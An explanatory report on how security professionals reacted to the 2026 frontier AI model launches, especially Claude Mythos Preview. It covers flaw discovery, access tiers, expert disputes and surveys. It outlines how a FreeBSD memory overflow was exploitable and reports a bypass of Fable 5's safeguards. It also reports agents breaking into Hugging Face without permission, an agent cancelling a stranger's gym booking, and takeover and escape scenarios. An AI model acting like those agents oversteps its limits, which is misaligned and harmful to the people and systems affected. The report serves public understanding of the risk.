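# Do new frontier AI models change the threat landscape? How the security community has reacted to model launches

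## What a model launch is said to change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In 2026, several companies that build them said their new models could find software flaws that experts had overlooked for years and, in some cases, write code to exploit them. Security professionals have since disagreed about how much this changes the "threat landscape", meaning who attacks computer systems, by what means, how often and with what effect. Some expect a surge of attacks. Others think little has changed, because most attackers already had easier ways in. They argue most about the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to offer to the public.

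### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow. Anthropic's testers found one that had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers, for 17 years. FreeBSD includes NFS, a service for sharing files across a network. The code that checks who is connecting copied part of the incoming message into a 96-byte area of memory, but its only length check allowed almost 400 bytes. A sender could therefore write past the end of that area and replace the values that tell the processor what to run next.

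*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found the flaw. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the source code on an isolated machine and asked it, in a short paragraph, to look for a security vulnerability. They also asked for exploits, meaning code or input that makes practical use of a vulnerability, so that they could rank the findings. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned this flaw with a working exploit that gave anyone who could reach the server over the internet complete control of it, without a password.

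If a criminal or a spy agency finds the flaw and keeps quiet, it has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know or use before the software's maker has a fix. (AI companies use the word more loosely, for any flaw the developer did not know about, so their totals of "zero-days" don't show how many are in attackers' hands.) A well-meaning finder reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic's team has professional reviewers check its most serious reports first, to avoid overwhelming maintainers, and commits to publishing the details no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting. Along the way the flaw receives a CVE, the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, in this case CVE-2026-4747. The maintainers then write and release a patch.

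Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, and this step is much slower. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that many systems stay unpatched for weeks, months or even years, often in hospitals and utilities that cannot easily take machines offline. The institute draws on a survey of 150 respondents who run industrial equipment, from TXOne Networks, a firm that sells protection for such equipment. Only 15% of organisations installed patches monthly or more often, and nearly half of respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise.

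An attacker can exploit a flaw before a patch exists, by finding the flaw or buying knowledge of it, or once the patch is released, by comparing the old code with the new to see where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that have a published fix many owners have not installed. In FreeBSD's case, an outside research company also built an exploit for the flaw with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model on general sale, though a person had to guide it. Owners have less time to install a patch when a model can write exploits quickly, and more patches to install when it can find flaws quickly.

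### Finding, exploiting, breaking in

Finding a flaw, building an exploit and running an intrusion are separate tasks, and a model that is good at one may not be good at another. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never wrote an exploit unaided in Anthropic's internal tests. Mythos Preview did far better, but it had trouble with the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. It found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack, because the kernel has several layers of protection. It did build attacks that go from an ordinary account on the machine to full control.

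The FreeBSD flaw was exploitable partly through bad luck. The usual guard against this sort of overflow did not cover that code, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's location in memory. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that from reading the source alone they might have thought the flaw unexploitable.

Intrusion takes longer, because the attacker has to find machines with the flaw, deliver the exploit, and then move through the network toward whatever is worth stealing or breaking. IAPS estimates that human operators can spend days or weeks on a single campaign. Attackers do much of this work without a new flaw, by exploiting known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and unsecured systems.

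### Who has a stake in an alarm

Members of the security community want different things, though journalists tend to write about them as one body. Researchers look for flaws for a salary, a bounty or a reputation. A warning about AI raises interest in their field, but their skill becomes less scarce if AI makes flaws easier to find. They have also long been tempted to sell serious flaws to brokers, criminals or governments, which IAPS observes is more lucrative than reporting them to a project that can pay little or nothing. For the maintainers of open-source software, the freely available code inside most commercial products, an alarm means many reports to check, sometimes with a donation attached. Defenders inside companies can use an alarm to win budget from their directors, but it also brings emergency patching and outages, and they lose credibility if nothing happens.

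Security vendors have the most obvious commercial interest in warning about new models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (May 2026) included endorsements from Cisco, SentinelOne, Snyk and others. In it, Snyk's chief innovation officer, Manoj Nair, said that "attackers are already weaponizing frontier models" and praised the partnership. He may well be right, but his company sells security products. Government agencies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gain authority and funding when the public takes a threat seriously, but lose trust when the threat they warned about doesn't materialize. AI developers also have an interest, since warning about a model's power advertises the model.

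### Capability, use and harm

A threat landscape can change at three levels: capability, use and harm. Capability is what a model can do when a competent person uses it. Use is what attackers actually do with it, which depends on access, price, habit and how well their existing methods work. Harm is the resulting damage, such as outages, stolen data and lost money. A fair test of harm measures added risk, which is the harm a new model makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allowed.

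The claim that Mythos Preview made FreeBSD servers easier to attack could be about capability, use or harm. It is true of capability, because the model produced a working exploit without human help. Anthropic's account doesn't support it as a claim about use, since the people it describes using the model were testers who then reported the flaw. As a claim about harm, it is false for owners who installed the patch, because their servers became safer than they had been for 17 years. Owners who ignored the patch are worse off because the flaw is now public.

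### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Within weeks, its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let a stranger crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In Linux, the model chained several flaws together to go from an ordinary account to full control. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this and attributed the skill to general gains in coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic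 engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a remote attack overnight and woken to a complete one.

Outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's account. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of them it published cryptographic hashes, short strings that will let it prove later that it already had the documents. The figure of thousands is partly a projection. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one grade in 98%. The estimate of how many other flaws were critical or high-severity assumes that the remaining reports would hold up as well. The published examples also vary in severity. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it, and the testers themselves thought the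 FFmpeg flaw was hard to exploit and not critical.

Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to refine new safeguards on a less risky model first. It also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic provided the head start through Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined it as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits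 ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of Opus 4.6, according to IAPS.

The institute also noted that the partners seemed to include no major maker of the equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories, such as Siemens or Rockwell. Those named make office and internet technology. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvao, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

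### Launches and access in 2026

Attackers can use only what they can reach, so the terms of access count for as much as the date.

| Date | Model and maker | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | The public |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Members of Project Glasswing: about 50 at first, with about 150 more announced in June |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Paying customers, with developers to follow; a more permissive version for selected defenders from 7 May |
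| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Paying customers and developers, with an older model answering security requests; nobody between 12 June and 1 July |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Members of Project Glasswing; nobody from 12 June, then some US organisations after approval on 26 June |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Moonshot's customers; from 27 July, anyone able to download and run it |
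| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Paying customers and developers, in stages; advanced security work for a small group of testers first |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Paying customers and developers, with less capable models answering many security requests |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Opus 4.6 is the baseline. It was publicly released on 5 February, according to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. It had no safeguards that block security requests.

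Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 went first to paying users of ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex. OpenAI then sorted its users into access levels, which it illustrated with an exploit for an already published flaw in a common web technology. The ordinary model refuses to write the exploit. The version for verified defenders writes it but will not aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for selected specialists, also builds the tool for using it against a live website. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

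Anthropic did something similar in June, when it released one underlying model under two names. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's members received Mythos 5 without those limits. The membership numbers come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

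Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone. The debate over restoring them was about how much risk they added. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass yielded some vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit, and every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

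Kimi K3 raises a different problem, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported that on launch day outsiders could not yet run the model themselves. Since 27 July they can, and when they do, no provider can block their requests or close their accounts. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* (Callahan, 2026) reported that British and American government testers had already found that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive operations.

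OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top grade on its scale and a first for any of its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the grade on the model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI still put the model on general sale with those safeguards, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market five months earlier. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* noted that users of the Free and Go plans did not have access.

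By November Anthropic was selling both versions. Paying customers get Fable 5.2, and when its safeguards flag a security request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 goes only to organisations that pass a verification programme. Since 6 October that programme has had three tiers for security teams, and Glasswing's original members are moving into one of them.

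## What security professionals said about the 2026 launches

Security professionals were arguing about Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although few of them could use it. Most who spoke publicly accepted that it was very good at finding flaws, but they disagreed about how much better it was than older models, whether it would help criminals much, and how much of the announcement was advertising. Their reactions were mostly alarmed in April and sceptical in May. Governments and technology companies issued their own warnings during the summer. By September, some well-known professionals were objecting to a different claim, that AI systems might take over networks by themselves.

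### Alarm in April

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo who is now chief product officer of the security firm Corridor, said defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the leading closed models at finding bugs. Ransomware groups, which lock up victims' files and demand payment, could then find flaws and turn them into attacks at very little cost. They would also leave no trace for the police, because no AI company would see what they asked the model to do.

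Stamos was less sure how long the trouble would last. If the new models were only one step better than the best people, they would find a huge but finite number of flaws, which defenders could work through. But if every release revealed kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, the work would never end.

Much of the alarm was about chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws that might achieve little separately. Researchers in Anthropic's launch video said Mythos Preview might find five vulnerabilities in one program and combine them into a single new attack. Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer at Cisco, a Glasswing partner, said in a statement for the launch that AI had "crossed a threshold" and that there was "no going back". Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger with no such tie to the programme, backed the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting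 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Officials wanted to be sure the banks knew about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday. None of Anthropic's published examples was specifically about a bank, although one browser attack would have let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

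More than 60 people took a single weekend to write a free guide to building a "Mythos-ready" security programme, and more than 250 chief information security officers (CISOs, who run security at their organisations) reviewed it, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. The publishers included the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

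Zach Lewis, who runs IT and security at the University of Health Sciences and Pharmacy in St. Louis, worried most about inexperienced attackers. He told Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez that an attacker with no programming background could have an AI agent do the work (*Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, 2026).

### Doubts in the first week

In the same article, David Lindner, the CISO of Contrast Security and a 25-year veteran of the field, said security professionals had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he said, so he didn't think Mythos changed anything. Attackers could already get in by posing as an employee's boss or as someone from the IT department, and a better bug-finder does little to stop that.

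Lindner expected the technology to spread almost as fast as Stamos predicted. He thought China would have its own version in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow within a year or two. So his indifference depended on attackers having no great need for the model, rather than on Anthropic restricting access to it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubted that Claude Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed. In his first post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he said he had not used the model and guessed that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected hype but had not yet read all the write-ups. His next post, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, gave more specific objections.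 The test ran without sandboxing, a protection that confines a program so that a break-in does not spread. Open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and the model's overall gains looked incremental to him. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. Marcus still thought that Mythos might do serious damage, and he argued in both posts for government regulation of AI.

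Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve the public. The suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic had suffered frequent outages and was rationing customers' use at busy times.

### What Bruce Schneier wrote

Sceptics often cite Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades. On 13 April, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. In the same post he wrote that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and that everyone who was panicking "is correct about the problem". He had no doubt about the big change itself, but couldn't say whether it had happened six months earlier, had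 just happened or was still six months off.

Schneier also mentioned that Aisle, a security company, had found the same flaws with older and cheaper public models. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, a sceptical round-up, quoted Schneier as concluding: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." That is close to what Schneier wrote about Aisle, but he went on to say that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. This helps defenders for now, because they only have to find and fix the flaw, but he expected the advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public.

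Sceptics could cite Schneier, whose blog carries a video interview titled *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. In it, he said the evidence so far was that Mythos "might not be" a step change. He was more careful in his essays. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security on 17 April, he and David Lie argued that outsiders couldn't judge the model because Anthropic had not disclosed how often it raised false alarms. The company had published only how well reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings on 198 reports. They added that the model was probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and factory controls, but that an attacker who knew those systems well could supply what it lacked.

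Eleven days later, Schneier and Barath Raghavan called Mythos "a real but incremental step" in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They acknowledged that a model from the year before might have found the same flaws, but said no model from five years before could have. They expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, at least for phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to update. For cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, which are not easy to update, they predicted perhaps "a few years of constant hacks".

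By 11 August, Schneier was writing on his blog, Schneier on Security, that AIs would find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. He gave the example of an agent that a man had asked for help with a gym class. It discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and it removed somebody else to move him up the waiting list. Schneier was sceptical about how new Mythos was, and his view of the danger was close to Stamos's.

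### The practitioners in May

Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a consultancy that tests companies' defences, wrote in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (17 April 2026) that anyone pretending Mythos was unimpressive was "coping". But he also wrote that most organisations were losing to phishing, stolen passwords, exposed equipment and known flaws that nobody had fixed, and that a frontier model would not change this. Elze worried about the small share of flaws that attackers can reach and use, because a model could help them turn those into working attacks sooner. Companies that had not yet installed an available patch would then be in more danger.

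Views like this dominated by the time AJ Vicens of Reuters reported on 20 May that early fears about Mythos were "looking overstated". His sources mostly thought the model was good but objected to the reaction, especially among governments. Isaac Evans, who founded the code-security company Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" but said the response was "not substantiated by what we actually know" about the model's effects in the field. He blamed a gap in communication between practitioners and policymakers.

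Evans had sounded more worried a month earlier. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), he described the model as a significant advance in a trend that favoured attackers, and was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access. He thought the biggest jump was in writing exploits. Models still report flaws that don't exist, but a model that can write a working exploit can prove a flaw is real and discard its own false alarms. Evans had not used Mythos himself, but people with early access had persuaded him that Anthropic's numbers were at least the right order of magnitude. Some critics said the flaws were nothing special because people could have found them, and he replied that people hadn't.

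The two statements are compatible, because in April Evans described what the model could do and where that might lead, and in May he described what had happened so far. In the April post he also warned customers that they would need to spend more on the kind of security that Semgrep sells, and he acknowledged that conflict of interest. His May remarks deserve somewhat more weight because in them he played down a panic from which his company could profit.

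Grieco's tone changed as well. He told Vicens that Mythos scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced people reduce false positives, which are reported flaws that don't exist. But to get the most from it, an organisation needed computing power and a good "harness", the software that gives a model its instructions and limits. He compared an unprepared user to a cyclist in a Formula One car, who might manage to drive in a straight line. This is consistent with his launch-day claim that there was no going back, but a tool that needs expert handling is less dangerous in a beginner's hands than Lewis had feared.

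Vicens also interviewed an anonymous vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, who had been using AI for months, "if not years", to find more bugs than anyone could deal with. The researcher said the hard part was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered, and fixing them without breaking anything. But the researcher also said Mythos found more flaws than earlier models, even with a weaker prompt, which lowered the barrier to entry. This first-hand account supports Lewis's worry, although the article is about exaggerated fears.

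Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official now at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, said attackers had "gotten really good without AI" and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour. She said most threats still did not rely on AI. She had knowledge of criminal cases that few of the other speakers had, but she was describing May 2026, when few criminals could have had access to anything like Mythos. Only nine days before her remarks, Google had announced its first case of a criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw.

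### Official warnings in the summer

Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the security blog flyingpenguin, told company boards on 8 June not to rely on Mythos yet. In *Mythos Glasswing Board Brief* (2026), he advised them to postpone any decision based on Anthropic's claims until 6 July, when the company's promised report was due. He complained that Anthropic had shown only 75 fixes for the 23,019 flaws the model had reported.

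Two weeks later, six heads of cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business leaders to act at once. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, published on 22 June. They said AI was lowering the barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

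The agency heads named no model, incident or figure. They may have seen classified evidence, but readers couldn't check it. They advised reducing the number of exposed systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, tightening access and rehearsing for a breach, and they acknowledged that none of this was new. These measures make sense whether or not Mythos is as good as Anthropic claimed, so a board could follow both the agencies' advice and Ottenheimer's.

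The mood was similar at Black Hat, the large security conference held in Las Vegas in early August. Researchers there said attackers were using AI to write software, scout targets and expand their operations, but still depended on phishing, stolen passwords and misconfigured systems (Virtualization Review, *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup*, 2026).

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations issued the broadest warning of the year. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months and that defenders had "a limited window" to prepare. They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident. They also asked governments to pay for protection where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities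 can't afford it, and AI companies to provide model access, money and training. More than 150 organisations eventually signed, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, major banks and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

The signatories predicted a surge without publishing evidence for it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that they had made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. Many of them also sell what they recommended. For example, they urged governments to speed up "trusted access" programmes, and OpenAI runs one.

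### September: a different argument

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, answered the letter with a mock newsletter, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2 September 2026), with headlines such as "The Window Is Closing!" FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", the security industry's term for scaring people into buying products. Martin pointed out that, in the same week as the letter, OpenAI had published a further report on how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face without permission. Anthropic had promised to disconnect its tests from the internet by default, which he noted had been standard practice among malware researchers since about 2009 to 2011. In his view, the AI companies were presenting accountability for their own products as a problem for everyone's security teams.

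Fifteen days later, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Derek B. Johnson, 2026) quoted several professionals who felt much the same. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at SentinelOne, took the agents' break-ins seriously but objected to people using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor their agents and restrict what they were allowed to do, at some loss of speed and capability. Martin rejected a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He said it was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, stay hidden or escape law enforcement.

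Johnson published two weeks after OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale, but these professionals were reacting mainly to the break-ins and to the AI companies' warnings about "rogue" models. Their arguments are only loosely related to the dispute that began in April. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves into the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers to run. That is a good objection to the idea of an AI escaping by itself, but a criminal who rents servers to run an open-weight model doesn't face the same obstacle.

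### What they were disagreeing about

Few practitioners disputed that Mythos Preview could do what Anthropic described, but they disagreed about how large the improvement was. Marcus and Schneier called it incremental, while Evans thought the model's ability to write exploits was new in quantity and sophistication. Controlled tests can settle much of this disagreement.

Stamos and Lindner were arguing about how the models would be used. Stamos was thinking about what criminals would do with one, and Lindner about what it would change for a security team that already had more flaws than it could fix. That backlog is less reassuring than Lindner made it sound, because attackers would start there if Elze is right that models help them turn known flaws into attacks sooner.

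Complaints about publicity don't resolve either question. Anthropic could have wanted attention, lacked the computing power for a general release and built a dangerous model, all at once. Evidence about a company's motives is a good reason to check its claims, but it is little help in judging whether they are true.

Officials and practitioners also had different aims. Bessent and Powell wanted banks to prepare for something that might happen, while Kaiser and the practitioners Vicens interviewed were mostly reporting what they had seen. Regulators have to act before practitioners see damage, but reacting to every forecast would waste the banks' time. Evans made a similar point about OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He joked that nobody at the Federal Reserve had called an emergency meeting over it, then added that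 maybe they should have.

### Whose word to trust

How much weight a statement deserves depends on what the speaker knows about attacks, whether they had used the model, and what they stood to gain.

| Speaker | Access to Mythos Preview | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Grieco | Through Cisco, a launch partner | Cisco sells security products and works with Anthropic |
| Unnamed researcher in the Reuters report | Early access | Unknown |
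| Isaac Evans | Second-hand, from people with early access | Semgrep sells code scanning |
| Alex Stamos | None disclosed | Corridor sells security software |
| David Lindner | None disclosed | Contrast Security sells application security |
| Cynthia Kaiser | None disclosed | Halcyon sells protection against ransomware |
| Justin Elze | None disclosed | TrustedSec sells security testing and advice |
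| Bruce Schneier | None disclosed | Writes and speaks about security |
| Gary Marcus | None, by his own account | Writes about AI and campaigns for regulation |

People with access can best judge the model's capability, but Anthropic chose which organisations got it and gave them usage credits. Few people could test the model without some relationship to the company. Even CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access as of 21 April, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), though Anthropic had briefed the agency. The unnamed researcher is therefore one of the more useful sources, having both used the model and criticised the reaction to it. However, because the researcher is anonymous, nobody outside Reuters can check for a conflict of interest.

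Vendors have something to sell whichever way the argument goes, and alarm helps them sell protection. On 21 July, Business Reporter ran *With Mythos, cyber-security was handed a gift. Are we already wasting It?* (2026) for its client Illumio, a security company. The article presented the model as a "once-in-a-lifetime window" that was closing. Investors put more than $700 million into start-ups that secure AI agents during the week around Black Hat, according to Futurum's *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* (2026). In *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026), Forrester complained that AI marketing at the conference had crowded out practical subjects such as industrial equipment and browser security.

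Sceptics can have a commercial interest too. A company whose product competes with a frontier model benefits if customers believe that cheaper tools do the same job, and a company that helps customers decide which flaws to fix benefits if they believe that finding flaws was never the problem. Both claims may well be true. Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Evans called the response excessive. Guerrero-Saade is a similar case. His employer endorsed OpenAI's programme for defenders in May, and in September he criticised the way people were talking about the danger.

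A company that finds malicious code on its network often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Kaiser's statement that most threats did not rely on AI therefore covers only the cases in which investigators would have noticed. Stamos had already warned that criminals running their own models would leave no traces. Expert testimony can establish what a model does for a skilled user and where security teams are struggling, but it is weak evidence of how often attackers use AI and how much damage follows.

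### Surveys

None of the 2026 surveys is sound enough to show whether these speakers were typical. The one most directly about Mythos came from CybaVerse, a British security firm, which questioned 141 professionals at the Infosecurity Europe trade fair in London in June. Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site Digit that 87% agreed that advanced AI could increase their organisation's exposure to cyber risk. The word "could" makes that statement easy to agree with. The sample was also small and drawn from a single trade fair, and CybaVerse sells protection.

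In a survey of 113 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, those with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). This suggests that alarm depends partly on how ready people feel, but it doesn't show that the more confident CISOs are safer. The ratings were also for AI risk in general, which can include mistakes by a company's own AI tools as well as attacks by outsiders.

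The larger surveys came before Mythos. In March, the consultancy BCG and GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts, surveyed 302 CISOs and found that 89% of companies had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the previous year and 35% had suffered significant operational or financial damage. The survey covered AI-assisted fraud and targeted deception as well as the exploitation of flaws, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about models that find vulnerabilities. It also depends on victims recognising that an attacker used AI.

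In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, 73% of respondents said AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) put the sample at more than 1,500 security and IT staff in its summary. The share of respondents who said their organisations were not adequately prepared for AI-driven threats fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and was 46% in 2026. It also varied by country, from 21% in Brazil to 77% in Japan, which probably reflects how people in different places answer such questions as well as how prepared they are. Respondents answered the 2026 survey before the Mythos announcement, so next year's will be the first in the series that could show whether the launches changed respondents' views.

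## The argument from a new capability to more attacks

Few of the professionals who argued about Claude Mythos Preview explained why better bug-finding would or wouldn't lead to more attacks. Whether it does depends partly on the model and largely on facts about attackers and their victims, some of which economists and security researchers had studied long before 2026.

### The slowest stage

An attack passes through several stages. The attacker needs a usable flaw, then a working exploit, then people to run the intrusion, and finally a way to turn access into money or to get the data out. A group can complete only as many attacks as its slowest stage allows:

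attacks completed = min(F, E, I, M)

The numbers below are invented, for an imaginary criminal group. F is the number of attacks a month that the group's supply of flaws could support. E, I and M are the corresponding numbers for its exploits, its operators' time and its means of taking out money or data.

| Attacks a month each stage could support | Today | Three times the flaws | The model also runs intrusions |
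|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Working exploits | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Operators' time | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Taking out money | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Attacks completed** | **5** | **5** | **12** |

Tripling the number of flaws doesn't lead to more attacks, because the operators still have time for only five. If the model also does most of the operators' work, the group can carry out 12 attacks. It can't go beyond that because it can't launder any more money.

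Even before AI, finding flaws and building exploits was probably not the slowest stage of an attack for well-funded attackers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group's collection. Once the group had an exploitable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, and 71% of the exploits took a month or less. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

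Getting money out of a bank account can be harder than getting into it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they notice a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can take with stolen bank passwords, so stealing more passwords would not bring in more money. Ransomware avoids this limit because the victims send the payment themselves. Herley mentioned it only as a possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. Criminals have since built a large business on it, so the difficulty of moving money probably holds them back less than it did when he wrote.

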